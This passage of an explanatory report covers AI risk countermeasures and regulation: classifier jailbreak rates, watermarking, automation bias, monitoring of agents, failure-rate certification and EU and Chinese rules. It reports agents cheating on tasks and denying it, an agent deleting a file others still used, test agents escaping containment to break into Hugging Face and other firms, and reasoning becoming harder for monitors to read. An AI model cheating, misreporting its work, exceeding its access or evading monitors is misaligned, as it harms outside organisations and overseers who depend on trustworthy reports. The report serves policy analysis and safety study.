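If *p* is 2.9 per cent, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is about 95 per cent. If *p* is 0.3 per cent, the rate for the most resistant model in Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, the chance is still 26 per cent.

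Real attempts aren't independent, though, as the same contest shows. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If chance alone had decided the outcome, nearly everyone who made that many attempts would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants did. Success probably depends heavily on skill and persistence. Classifiers therefore seem much better at stopping casual misuse than determined experts, who are also more likely to be able to use the answers. Outside a contest, a provider can at least suspend an account after the first few suspicious requests.

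*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive method for detecting misuse that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation for harm and give it a priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. These figures don't account for harm that both the method and the classifier missed.

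Even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent creates a lot of work. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations the method would catch 78 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, which is why the priority score matters. Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

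Companies can now automate the testing of classifiers too. In 2026 Anthropic set out to build a system that finds weaknesses in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* state that it met the goal in October, after comparing the system with the results of paid searches between April and September. Anthropic made this assessment itself. If the result holds, defenders can find weaknesses faster, but well-funded attackers could presumably build a similar system.

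None of this protects an open-weight model, because whoever runs a downloaded copy can simply leave the classifiers out.

### Labels and watermarks

A visible label, such as a caption under a synthetic video, informs people directly. A watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect. In 2024, TC260 asked for standards on both, which it calls explicit and implicit labels. However, its table matches the hazard of unlabelled content to a measure against tampering with models.

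Text has no pixels in which to hide a signal, so developers use statistics. In the method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each new token, and the software nudges the model towards green ones. A detector that knows the rule counts them. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about *T*/2, and the detector calculates how far the actual number *G* lies above that:

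*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T* / 2)

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 4.2, a score ordinary text would reach less than once in 50,000 times. If 13 of 20 are green, the proportion is the same but *z* is only 1.3, and ordinary text would score at least that high about 13 per cent of the time. The method therefore works better on essays than on short posts. Thorough rewriting weakens the signal.

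In the largest field test of text watermarking, Google DeepMind compared almost 20 million watermarked and unmarked answers from its chatbot and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). Watermarking text is therefore practical for a company that wants to do it.

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38 per cent and visible deepfake labels in 18 per cent. The study was done before the EU's marking duties applied, so compliance may be better by now. It will not become complete, because a fraudster can choose an open model and turn the watermark off. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a picture is real, and people who get used to seeing labels may trust unlabelled fakes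 more.

### Human oversight of decisions

Experiments give little reason for confidence in the assumption behind Article 14, that a person who can override a system will do so when it is wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations, in 1,526 scenarios. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they followed its recommendations in up to 90 per cent of cases, although they were free to disagree.

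Training doesn't seem to stop doctors from relying on wrong AI advice. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a course on AI worked through six written cases (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*). Half could consult AI advice that was correct in every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3. The trial was small, and doctors might take more care with a real patient, though they would also have less time.

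Both experiments tested people who saw the machine's answer before settling on their own. A recruiter could instead rank a sample of applicants before looking at the software's ranking, which takes longer but gives an independent opinion. It also helps to count how often staff overrule the software. If they have never done so in 5,000 decisions, they may not be checking it. Wilson and colleagues found a small improvement when people took a test of their own unconscious associations beforehand. These people were 13 per cent more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

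### Monitoring agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps in an hour, too many for a person to approve one by one. Developers therefore limit what the agent can reach (containment) and add a monitor, usually another AI model, that checks the agent's actions and written reasoning. A blocking monitor stops a suspicious step before it takes effect, while an asynchronous monitor raises an alarm afterwards, which is less disruptive but may come too late.

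The simplest measure is to instruct models not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 records individually. Without a warning, 37.1 per cent of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Stricter instructions reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Under the strictest, eight models still cheated successfully, and for four models a warning made cheating more common. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is not much use. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it.

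Much depends on which model a company buys. Gray Swan's tracker also measures cheating on ordinary office and programming work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from Gray Swan with those in InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

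| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between Google DeepMind's models is almost as wide as the gap between companies, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. The low scores show that frequent cheating is avoidable, but not which training methods prevent it. A model that recognised the test could also have behaved better than it would in real use.

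The most telling evidence on monitors comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later statement that the monitor it deployed after the accident would have alerted its security team "more than a day before" the break-in. This is OpenAI's reconstruction of its own accident, so it is weaker evidence than a test on new incidents would be, but it suggests that the agents' written reasoning revealed what they were doing.

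Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar failure of containment that summer. In three incidents, its models, running without their usual cyber safeguards for a test, gained access to real computers because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. As with the faulty data filter, nobody noticed that the intended protection wasn't working. The company also blames the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

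Monitors that rely on written reasoning may be becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that more of a model's thinking may happen outside its text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

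The alternative is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which is possible only if the description carries information about the activations. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention it. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description that reads well can still be wrong.

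Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand fully how models work, but by December 2026 it was focusing on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey writes that doubts about written reasoning make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

### Which hazards have a tested countermeasure?

The best-tested countermeasures are the classifiers that stop developer-hosted models from giving out weapons knowledge. They have faced millions of attempts to bypass them, and researchers have published their failure rates. For open-weight models, only filtering the training data offers comparable protection, and the main experiment used small models. The countermeasure for undisclosed AI content works when the toolmaker cooperates. To reduce biased decisions, developers can measure error rates and improve the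 data, but the human reviewers who are supposed to catch the remaining errors often miss them.

Poisoning is harder to counter than its five entries in the Chinese table suggest, because a filter would have to be almost perfect. The table's countermeasure for cyberattacks fits the hazard even less well. TC260 recommended protecting models from interference during operation, which helps the model's owner, not the victim of the attack. Misuse detection of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe is more relevant, but only for models that a company hosts.

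Researchers have measured parts of the loss-of-control problem, such as how often agents cheat, but nobody can safely test a full loss of control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) instead builds an argument from separate claims. It rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended) as "likely" to be mitigated. The rating drops to "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does, although Anthropic considers severe misalignment of that kind very unlikely.

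Some of the wider effects on society have no technical countermeasure. In 2024, TC260 matched the disruption of traditional industries and employment to two measures, emergency controls in key sectors and data filtering to prevent discrimination, but neither would protect jobs.

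## How much remaining risk is acceptable?

Countermeasures reduce risks but seldom remove them, so somebody has to decide when a system is safe enough to sell. For high-risk systems in the EU, the provider decides first. Article 9 of the AI Act describes how the provider should decide but sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

### The cycle in Article 9

Suppose a company is building a model for emergency departments that reads a nurse's notes and recommends which patients a doctor should see first. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. When the company first goes through the Article 9 steps, it might find that the model could mistake a heart attack for indigestion, or that a busy nurse could accept every recommendation without reading it, and take measures against both. Once hospitals use the model, their data may reveal further problems, perhaps that it performs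 badly in a heatwave. The company then goes through the steps again.

A measure against one risk can change others. One on-screen warning may help a nurse catch an error, but a nurse who sees twenty will learn to click them away. The European Commission's text requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact, how much training to expect of users, and whether the system is likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups.

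The provider must then check that the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Several small risks can add up to a large one, and a low total can hide a danger that falls entirely on one group of patients. If either result is unacceptable, the provider needs further measures. Teichmann concludes that a provider shouldn't release a system if even state-of-the-art measures can't make its residual risk acceptable.

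The "probabilistic thresholds" for the tests before sale are numbers, but the law lets each company choose its own. One company might allow one dangerous error per 1,000 patients and a competitor one per 100,000, provided each threshold is "appropriate" to the system's purpose. Setting the threshold in advance at least stops a company from choosing one to fit the test results.

The Commission's 2021 draft told providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but one more test or safeguard is nearly always possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this requirement unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and argued for a standard of reasonableness. The final law instead uses "technically feasible", which still seems to depend on what engineers can do, regardless of cost. Lawyers disagree about whether the word "acceptable" lets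 a provider consider cost or weigh the risk against the system's usefulness. The EU's medical device rules expressly allow manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits to patients, but Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't mention benefits.

### How older fields draw the line

British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the rule, takes the phrase's meaning from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. For example, an employer would not have to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but would have to spend it to prevent an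 explosion that could kill 150 people.

Most decisions fall somewhere between these extremes, and HSE has no simple formula for them. Its inspectors usually compare a workplace with good practice that the regulator has recognised after discussions with employers, unions and others. If a new technology has no such practice, HSE goes back to comparing the risk with the sacrifice.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, showed how inspectors could make that comparison at major chemical sites. It divided risks into three regions by a person's yearly chance of death. A company had to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, following good practice was normally enough. A risk between the two was tolerable only if it was as low as reasonably practicable. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and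 mentioned a suggestion that companies might have to spend up to ten times the benefit. A £5 million measure expected to save one life costs about three times its benefit, so a plant close to the intolerable region might have to pay for it and a much safer plant might not. HSE admitted that it was unclear how quickly the ratio of cost to benefit should rise with the risk.

Aviation regulators set targets for how rare particular failures must be, with stricter targets for failures that have worse effects. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites European rules for vertical take-off aircraft, which allow minor failures once in a thousand flight hours but catastrophic ones, in the strictest category, only once in a billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines its rarest class, "extremely improbable", in words, as failures that nobody expects in the total operational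 life of all airplanes of a given type (*14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, 2024). The two standards roughly agree. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a one-in-a-billion failure would occur 0.3 times on average over the fleet's 300 million flight hours.

A target covers only the failures that somebody anticipated. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software met its specification but acted on false readings from a single sensor.

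### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions in which that limit must hold, ε, such as a certain amount of glare on a camera or a number of typing errors in a text. The developer then has to prove that a statistical upper bound on its system's failure rate under those conditions, not just the best estimate, is no higher than δ. The tester doesn't need to see inside the model, so outsiders can repeat the test.

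A simpler test than the one Levy and Perl use shows how such a proof works. Suppose the triage model handles *n* independent cases, drawn from the kind of patients it will meet in use, without a dangerous error. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

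because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher error rate, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 30,000 clean cases. If hospitals then use the model a million times a year, a rate just within the bound would still mean about 100 dangerous errors a year.

A good model can easily fail this test. A model that errs once in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. The company could plan a larger test, of about 47,000 cases, that allows one error. It must not keep repeating the original test until the model passes by chance. A model with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 passes one time in twenty, so in twenty fresh attempts it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. The authority therefore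 needs to see every attempt.

It also matters which cases the company counts. If one patient in a hundred has a life-threatening condition, 30,000 cases include only 300 such patients. If the model misses none of them, the company can claim only that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 patients with the condition. By counting all 30,000 cases, the company could also correctly claim fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 cases, which makes the model look safer.

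Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider may treat a harm it has never observed as having zero probability, which rewards companies for collecting little data. An upper bound prevents this, because a company that tests only 100 cases and finds no errors can claim only that its error rate is below 3 per cent.

### The tools behind the proposal

Levy and Perl rely on two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA starts with an input that the model handles correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA can use the curve to calculate how often the model would give a wrong answer, even if it gave none in the sample. A standard test checks whether the scores fit the curve, and if they don't, a mathematical transformation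 can sometimes make them fit.

gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Levy and Perl apply the method to an automatic braking system, where the failures to consider include glare, a scratched lens and noise from an ageing sensor. They weight each failure rate by how often a car meets that condition, so a problem that arises in one hour in a hundred uses up less of the permitted total than one that is always present. The example is a proof of concept without measured results.

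The calculation is least certain for rare failures. Most scores in a sample may fit a bell curve, but the dangerous ones lie in the far tail, where there may be no data. When researchers tested language models with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for fitting a bell curve. RoMA's estimate was still close in one comparison, at 94.44 per cent against a true figure of 94.61, but that gap of 0.17 percentage points is seventeen times a permitted error rate of 1 in 10,000. If the check fails, the developer can narrow the range of conditions and mark the rest as uncertified, or test every possible input, which is practical only in small cases.

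The margin for sampling error is another obstacle. It comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is very conservative. Even if every score were perfect, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 150 million inputs, compared with 30,000 in the simple test. For the aviation target of one in a billion, which they adopt for the brakes, 99 per cent confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images if each counted as one trial. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The method could support a target of 1 in 100, which takes about 15,000 inputs, but not the aviation standard that inspired it.

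gRoMA also examines only inputs that the model gets right to begin with. A triage model that misses the same kind of heart attack every time would lose no marks for it. The certificate therefore measures how well correct answers withstand small disturbances, and an authority would still need an ordinary test of how often the model is wrong.

### When a clean record misleads

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the cases the model will be used on later. Thirty thousand records from one hospital may all come from the same equipment and reflect the same note-taking habits, so they contain less information than 30,000 independent cases would. Later cases may differ from the test cases, for example if another hospital treats more children or a new virus changes which illness a cough most likely indicates. Testers must also know the right answer in each case.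 If the doctors who check the model overlook one dangerous error in five, the true rate could be a quarter higher than the rule's upper bound.

Levy and Perl say that their certificate no longer applies once conditions move outside the tested range, and that the developer must test again after any material update. They suggest a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and switches the system to a safe fallback. A car might slow down, and a triage model might leave the decision to a nurse. Levy and Perl also cite research in which minor changes to a prompt's form, with its meaning intact, switched leading language models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

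The inference also fails when someone attacks the model, because a random sample measures how often a failure turns up by chance, while an attacker searches for one. A wording that defeats a model's safeguards might appear once in ten million random prompts, but after someone posts it online, anyone can use it. RoMA's scope excludes deliberate attacks.

This kind of testing cannot measure the risk of rare catastrophes. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion uses would take three billion test cases without a failure, and nobody can run repeated trials of an AI-designed pandemic. An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. A hundred triage errors spread over a year and many hospitals are serious, but a hundred in one night, after a faulty update, could overwhelm every hospital that relies on the model. A provider has to guard against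 such events through the system's design, for example by releasing updates to one hospital at a time.

### Can harm to rights be put on a scale?

All this arithmetic depends on people agreeing on what counts as an error and roughly how bad it is, which is harder when the harm is to someone's rights. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, on a forum run by an EU-funded standards project, Prinzie gives the example of software that wrongly rejects a student from a course. Prinzie says there are many methods for setting an acceptable risk to health and safety but a lack of them for fundamental rights, and that a system's benefits typically can't compensate for infringing a right. The only reply recommended transparency and consulting the people affected, but didn't explain how to set an acceptable level of risk.

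The objection is only partly right. A university can count how many qualified applicants its software rejects and compare the rates for different groups, but the severity of each rejection is much harder to measure. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a loss of privacy may leave no visible trace beyond a fear of future misuse, and that property can be worth far more to its owner than its market price. In its own impact assessment for the Act, the Commission said it couldn't express effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts do sometimes set a sum, and one ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the EU, but paying such compensation doesn't make it lawful to repeat the violation.

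Gasiola and colleagues argue that severity can still be ranked. A court does this whenever it decides that one person's data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business. Assessors could likewise grade harms as low, medium, high or very high without giving them a price.

Grades such as "medium" and "very high" let us compare two harms but not add them up. We can't tell from the grades whether fifty medium harms are worse than one very high one, yet Article 9 requires a judgement on the overall residual risk. Many companies turn such grades into numbers from 1 to 5 and multiply likelihood by severity. On that scale, a fairly common minor harm (3 × 2 = 6) outranks a rare grave one (1 × 5 = 5). If each grade instead counts double the one below it (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the rare grave harm ranks higher (1 × 16 = 16 against 4 × 2 = 8). The order therefore depends on which scale the form's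 designer chose.

Gasiola and colleagues would not rely on such a score alone. They would weigh the possible harm against the system's purpose, and then weigh the remaining risk against the burden of further rules. They argue that no purpose can outweigh the harm if a system infringes the core of a right. They also recommend estimating probability in several ways, so that a company can't present only the most favorable figure.

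Teichmann uses existing law to limit how much risk is acceptable. The Act has no numerical threshold for bias or intrusion, but if a system still discriminates systematically after the provider has done its best, the residual risk would probably be unacceptable because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. Below that limit, Teichmann reads Article 9 much like the British rule, so a provider could leave out measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This is an interpretation, since Article 9 contains no explicit test of gross disproportion, and a court might be stricter.

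Teichmann also expects the acceptable level of risk to fall as technology improves. Suppose a system that balances an electricity grid could still cause a blackout in very rare conditions. If others have solved the problem in similar systems, the provider can hardly call the risk acceptable. If nobody has, the provider may be able to call it acceptable until somebody does. HSE is more lenient. It doesn't automatically require the best available control, or one that a few employers have adopted voluntarily, because the cost may still be grossly disproportionate.

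### Who decides?

The phrase "judged to be acceptable" leaves open who does the judging. In practice the provider judges first, and a regulator or court may disagree later, perhaps after somebody has been hurt. Harmonised standards could narrow the provider's discretion, but Levy and Perl find that current AI standards deal almost entirely with procedures rather than the results a system must achieve.

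Levy and Perl want public authorities to set failure rates after open debate, and compare the decision to setting a speed limit. Some people will die on the roads at any permitted speed, and society accepts this for the sake of mobility. They say no major jurisdiction has yet made a comparable decision for AI. The authority would need a baseline to compare the system with. If nurses working alone made a dangerous error once in 2,000 cases, a triage model that made one in 10,000 would prevent harm, and a limit stricter than that could lead to deaths by keeping the model out of hospitals.

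A public number for acceptable risk makes most sense for physical harms that people can count, in uses common enough to justify the work of setting it. For rights, it seems better to combine firm legal limits with written reasons that the people affected can challenge. A provider could still report error rates for each group, but wouldn't have to pretend that a score can determine whether those rates are fair.

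Even a well-chosen limit on risk wouldn't necessarily make a system trustworthy. Levy and Perl report a criticism by Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt that the AI Act confuses acceptable risk with trustworthiness, which also depends on the legitimacy of the institutions involved. A patient might accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a hospital that publishes its errors and answers complaints, but distrust the same risk from a company that chose the threshold, ran the test and profits from the sale. Outside certification would help with the testing, but Levy and Perl concede that a certificate means only as much as the threshold behind it, which has to be public and defensible to the people who bear the risk.

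## What must researchers and model developers do?

Under the AI Act, a developer's duties depend first on what it has done with its model. A scientist who trains a model only to study it is largely outside the Act. A company still building and testing a model is exempt for now, though lawyers dispute how far the exemption extends. If others build on a model, its developer must document it, tell them what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of its training data. The Chinese committee TC260 instead asks developers to take precautions from the planning stage, whether or not they release the model.

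### The scientist's exemption

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, from the Act if they are developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). The exemption would cover a small language model that a doctoral student trains to hide its goal, solely to test whether a lie detector can catch it. The preamble, on the same site, explains that the law should respect the freedom of science. Researchers must still follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

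The word "sole" keeps the exemption narrow. If the student also uses a commercial chatbot to analyse her results, the Act still applies to the chatbot because it was not developed specifically for science.

The Act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law. That law separates experiments done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year from research that develops a product or scales up its manufacture. By analogy, the student's experiment would be scientific research, while work on a faster way to train next year's commercial model would be product research.

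Pistillo, of Apollo Research, admits that the analogy has limits. The physics laboratory CERN does pure science on an enormous scale, so size can't be decisive. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a study of why models produce deceptive answers may later improve a product.

Publishing the model can end the exemption. According to the law firm Freshfields, a developer places a general-purpose model on the market when it first makes the model available in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge or through a public repository. A student who uploads her model so that colleagues can check her results may not be engaged in commercial activity, but a university spin-off that does the same probably is. Pistillo also cites legal scholars who think that any public release probably rules out a "sole" scientific purpose. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*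 (2025) argues that in many cases the Act doesn't account for how AI researchers work. The consequences are usually mild for a small, specialised model, since the duties described below apply only to general-purpose models.

### Before release

A separate exemption in Article 2(8) covers companies' product research, testing and development before anyone places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies. The exemption ends when the company tests its product in real-world conditions or releases it.

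*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes real-world testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants, that gathers data and checks whether a system meets the legal requirements. Running a triage model on old patient records still counts as laboratory testing, but the research exemption no longer applies if nurses try the model for a month in a working emergency department. For high-risk systems, Springlex's *Article 60* requires a written plan covering the trial's aims, methods, location, duration, participants and monitoring.

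Release is harder to define, because companies often use a model internally before they sell it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Under recital 97 of the Act's preamble, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided that they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, from another law firm, Weil, therefore concludes that internal models are generally out of scope unless they fail either condition. The Act would normally not cover a model that takes minutes at staff meetings, but it would cover one that ranks the company's own job applicants.

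Putting a system into service for one's own use also means use in the EU. A laboratory in San Francisco could argue that the Act does not cover an internal model that never leaves California. Pistillo replies that the Act could still apply if staff in Europe use the system or its output, but calls the matter an open question.

### Once others can build on the model

A company that builds hiring software on someone else's model gets some help from Article 53. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must do four things:

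- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect authors' refusals to let others mine their work
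- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the Commission's AI Office

The AI Office issued the template in July 2025 (Clifford Chance, *EU AI Act*, 2025). The second duty is limited because the model's provider may protect its trade secrets. The hiring company may learn that the model performs poorly on CVs in Finnish without learning which websites supplied its English training text. The public summary helps copyright holders more than customers, but it need only be "sufficiently detailed", so it is arguable how much a novelist can find out about the use of her books. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September 2026 that some providers had still published no summary and that the Commission was pressing them for one.

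Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption presumably exists because people who have the model itself need less documentation, though they still need some. A start-up, for example, can't tell from the weights that a model fails in Finnish, so it has to run its own tests. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers also have the extra duties described earlier.

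Article 53 requires developers to record their tests but doesn't prescribe which tests to run. Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer can use the EU's code of practice to show that it complies with these duties too.

### What China asks of developers

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) contains ten guidelines for developers of models and algorithms. They apply from an earlier stage than Article 53 does, starting when a team first plans a project. At that stage, the team should discuss the ethics internally, consult experts, and listen to the public and likely users. It should also know where its data came from, acquire the data lawfully, secure the computers and encrypt the data used in training, and check the model for bias.

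The guidelines on testing are the most concrete. Developers should test regularly. Before each test, they should define its aims and scope and assemble varied data that cover every intended use. They should set clear rules for manual and automated tests, try the model in a simulated environment, and write a detailed report that analyses the problems and proposes improvements. They should also find out how well the product withstands outside interference and warn service providers and users about what they find.

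Developers should make sure that commercial versions can be rolled back to earlier ones. If an update on Monday makes a triage model miss heart attacks, a hospital could then return to Friday's version within the hour. This works only if the developer has also kept the matching datasets organized, which the same guideline requires.

Other Chinese rules make parts of this voluntary guidance compulsory. The most important are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, and trial rules on ethics review, which took effect that December. China's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law also apply.

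| Guideline for developers | Binding rule on the same subject |
|---|---|
| Ethics review | The trial rules require a review committee at organisations whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas |
| Lawful data | The Interim Measures require lawful sources and respect for intellectual property; personal data need consent or another legal basis |
| Secure training environment | The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to guard against intrusion and data theft |
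| Bias assessment | The Interim Measures require steps against discrimination in choosing data and designing algorithms |
| Planned safety tests with reports | The Interim Measures require a security assessment, but only for services that could sway or mobilise the public |
| Return to an earlier version | No direct counterpart in these rules |

China's binding rules also contain a research exemption. The Interim Measures don't apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Much of the guidance on bias and testing remains voluntary for models still in development.

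### When a test reaches the outside world

In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's broke into those of three outside organisations. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in a similar way. The models affected real organisations, but their developers were testing them, and Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing before release.

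The case for the exemption starts from that wording, which covers "any" such activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (roughly, "unreleased AI models come to the law's attention"), combines this exclusion with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", which both depend on release. An unreleased model could therefore fall outside the duties to evaluate models, secure them and report incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, traces the difficulty to the Act's design as product legislation, which is built around the moment a product goes on sale.

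The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". The Commission considers that lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run, long before customers see the model, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) also reports. This fits the exemption if the model eventually goes on sale, since the duties can then also cover its development. Oddly, though, whether a break-in in January breached the Act could depend on whether the company releases the model in March, and a company could escape the duties by never releasing a model that caused alarm.

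Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act's scope. This matters because, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI's staff were already using that model in their daily work, and the use had a link to the EU, recital 97 might bring it under the Act. The argument is much weaker if the model existed only for experiments. Pistillo, writing before the incidents, thought that covering weaker internal systems but not the most capable models would distort enforcement.

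Applying the clause on real-world testing to these break-ins would stretch the Act's definition, which covers planned trials with participants, because nobody planned the break-ins. Still, an agent inside Hugging Face's servers is certainly outside the laboratory, and it seems perverse for a company to keep its exemption because its containment failed.

On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the better argument for a model used only in experiments. The Commission's position is stronger for any model that was already on sale or in use inside the company, because Article 2(8) covers only what happens before that point. California avoided much of this dispute because SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

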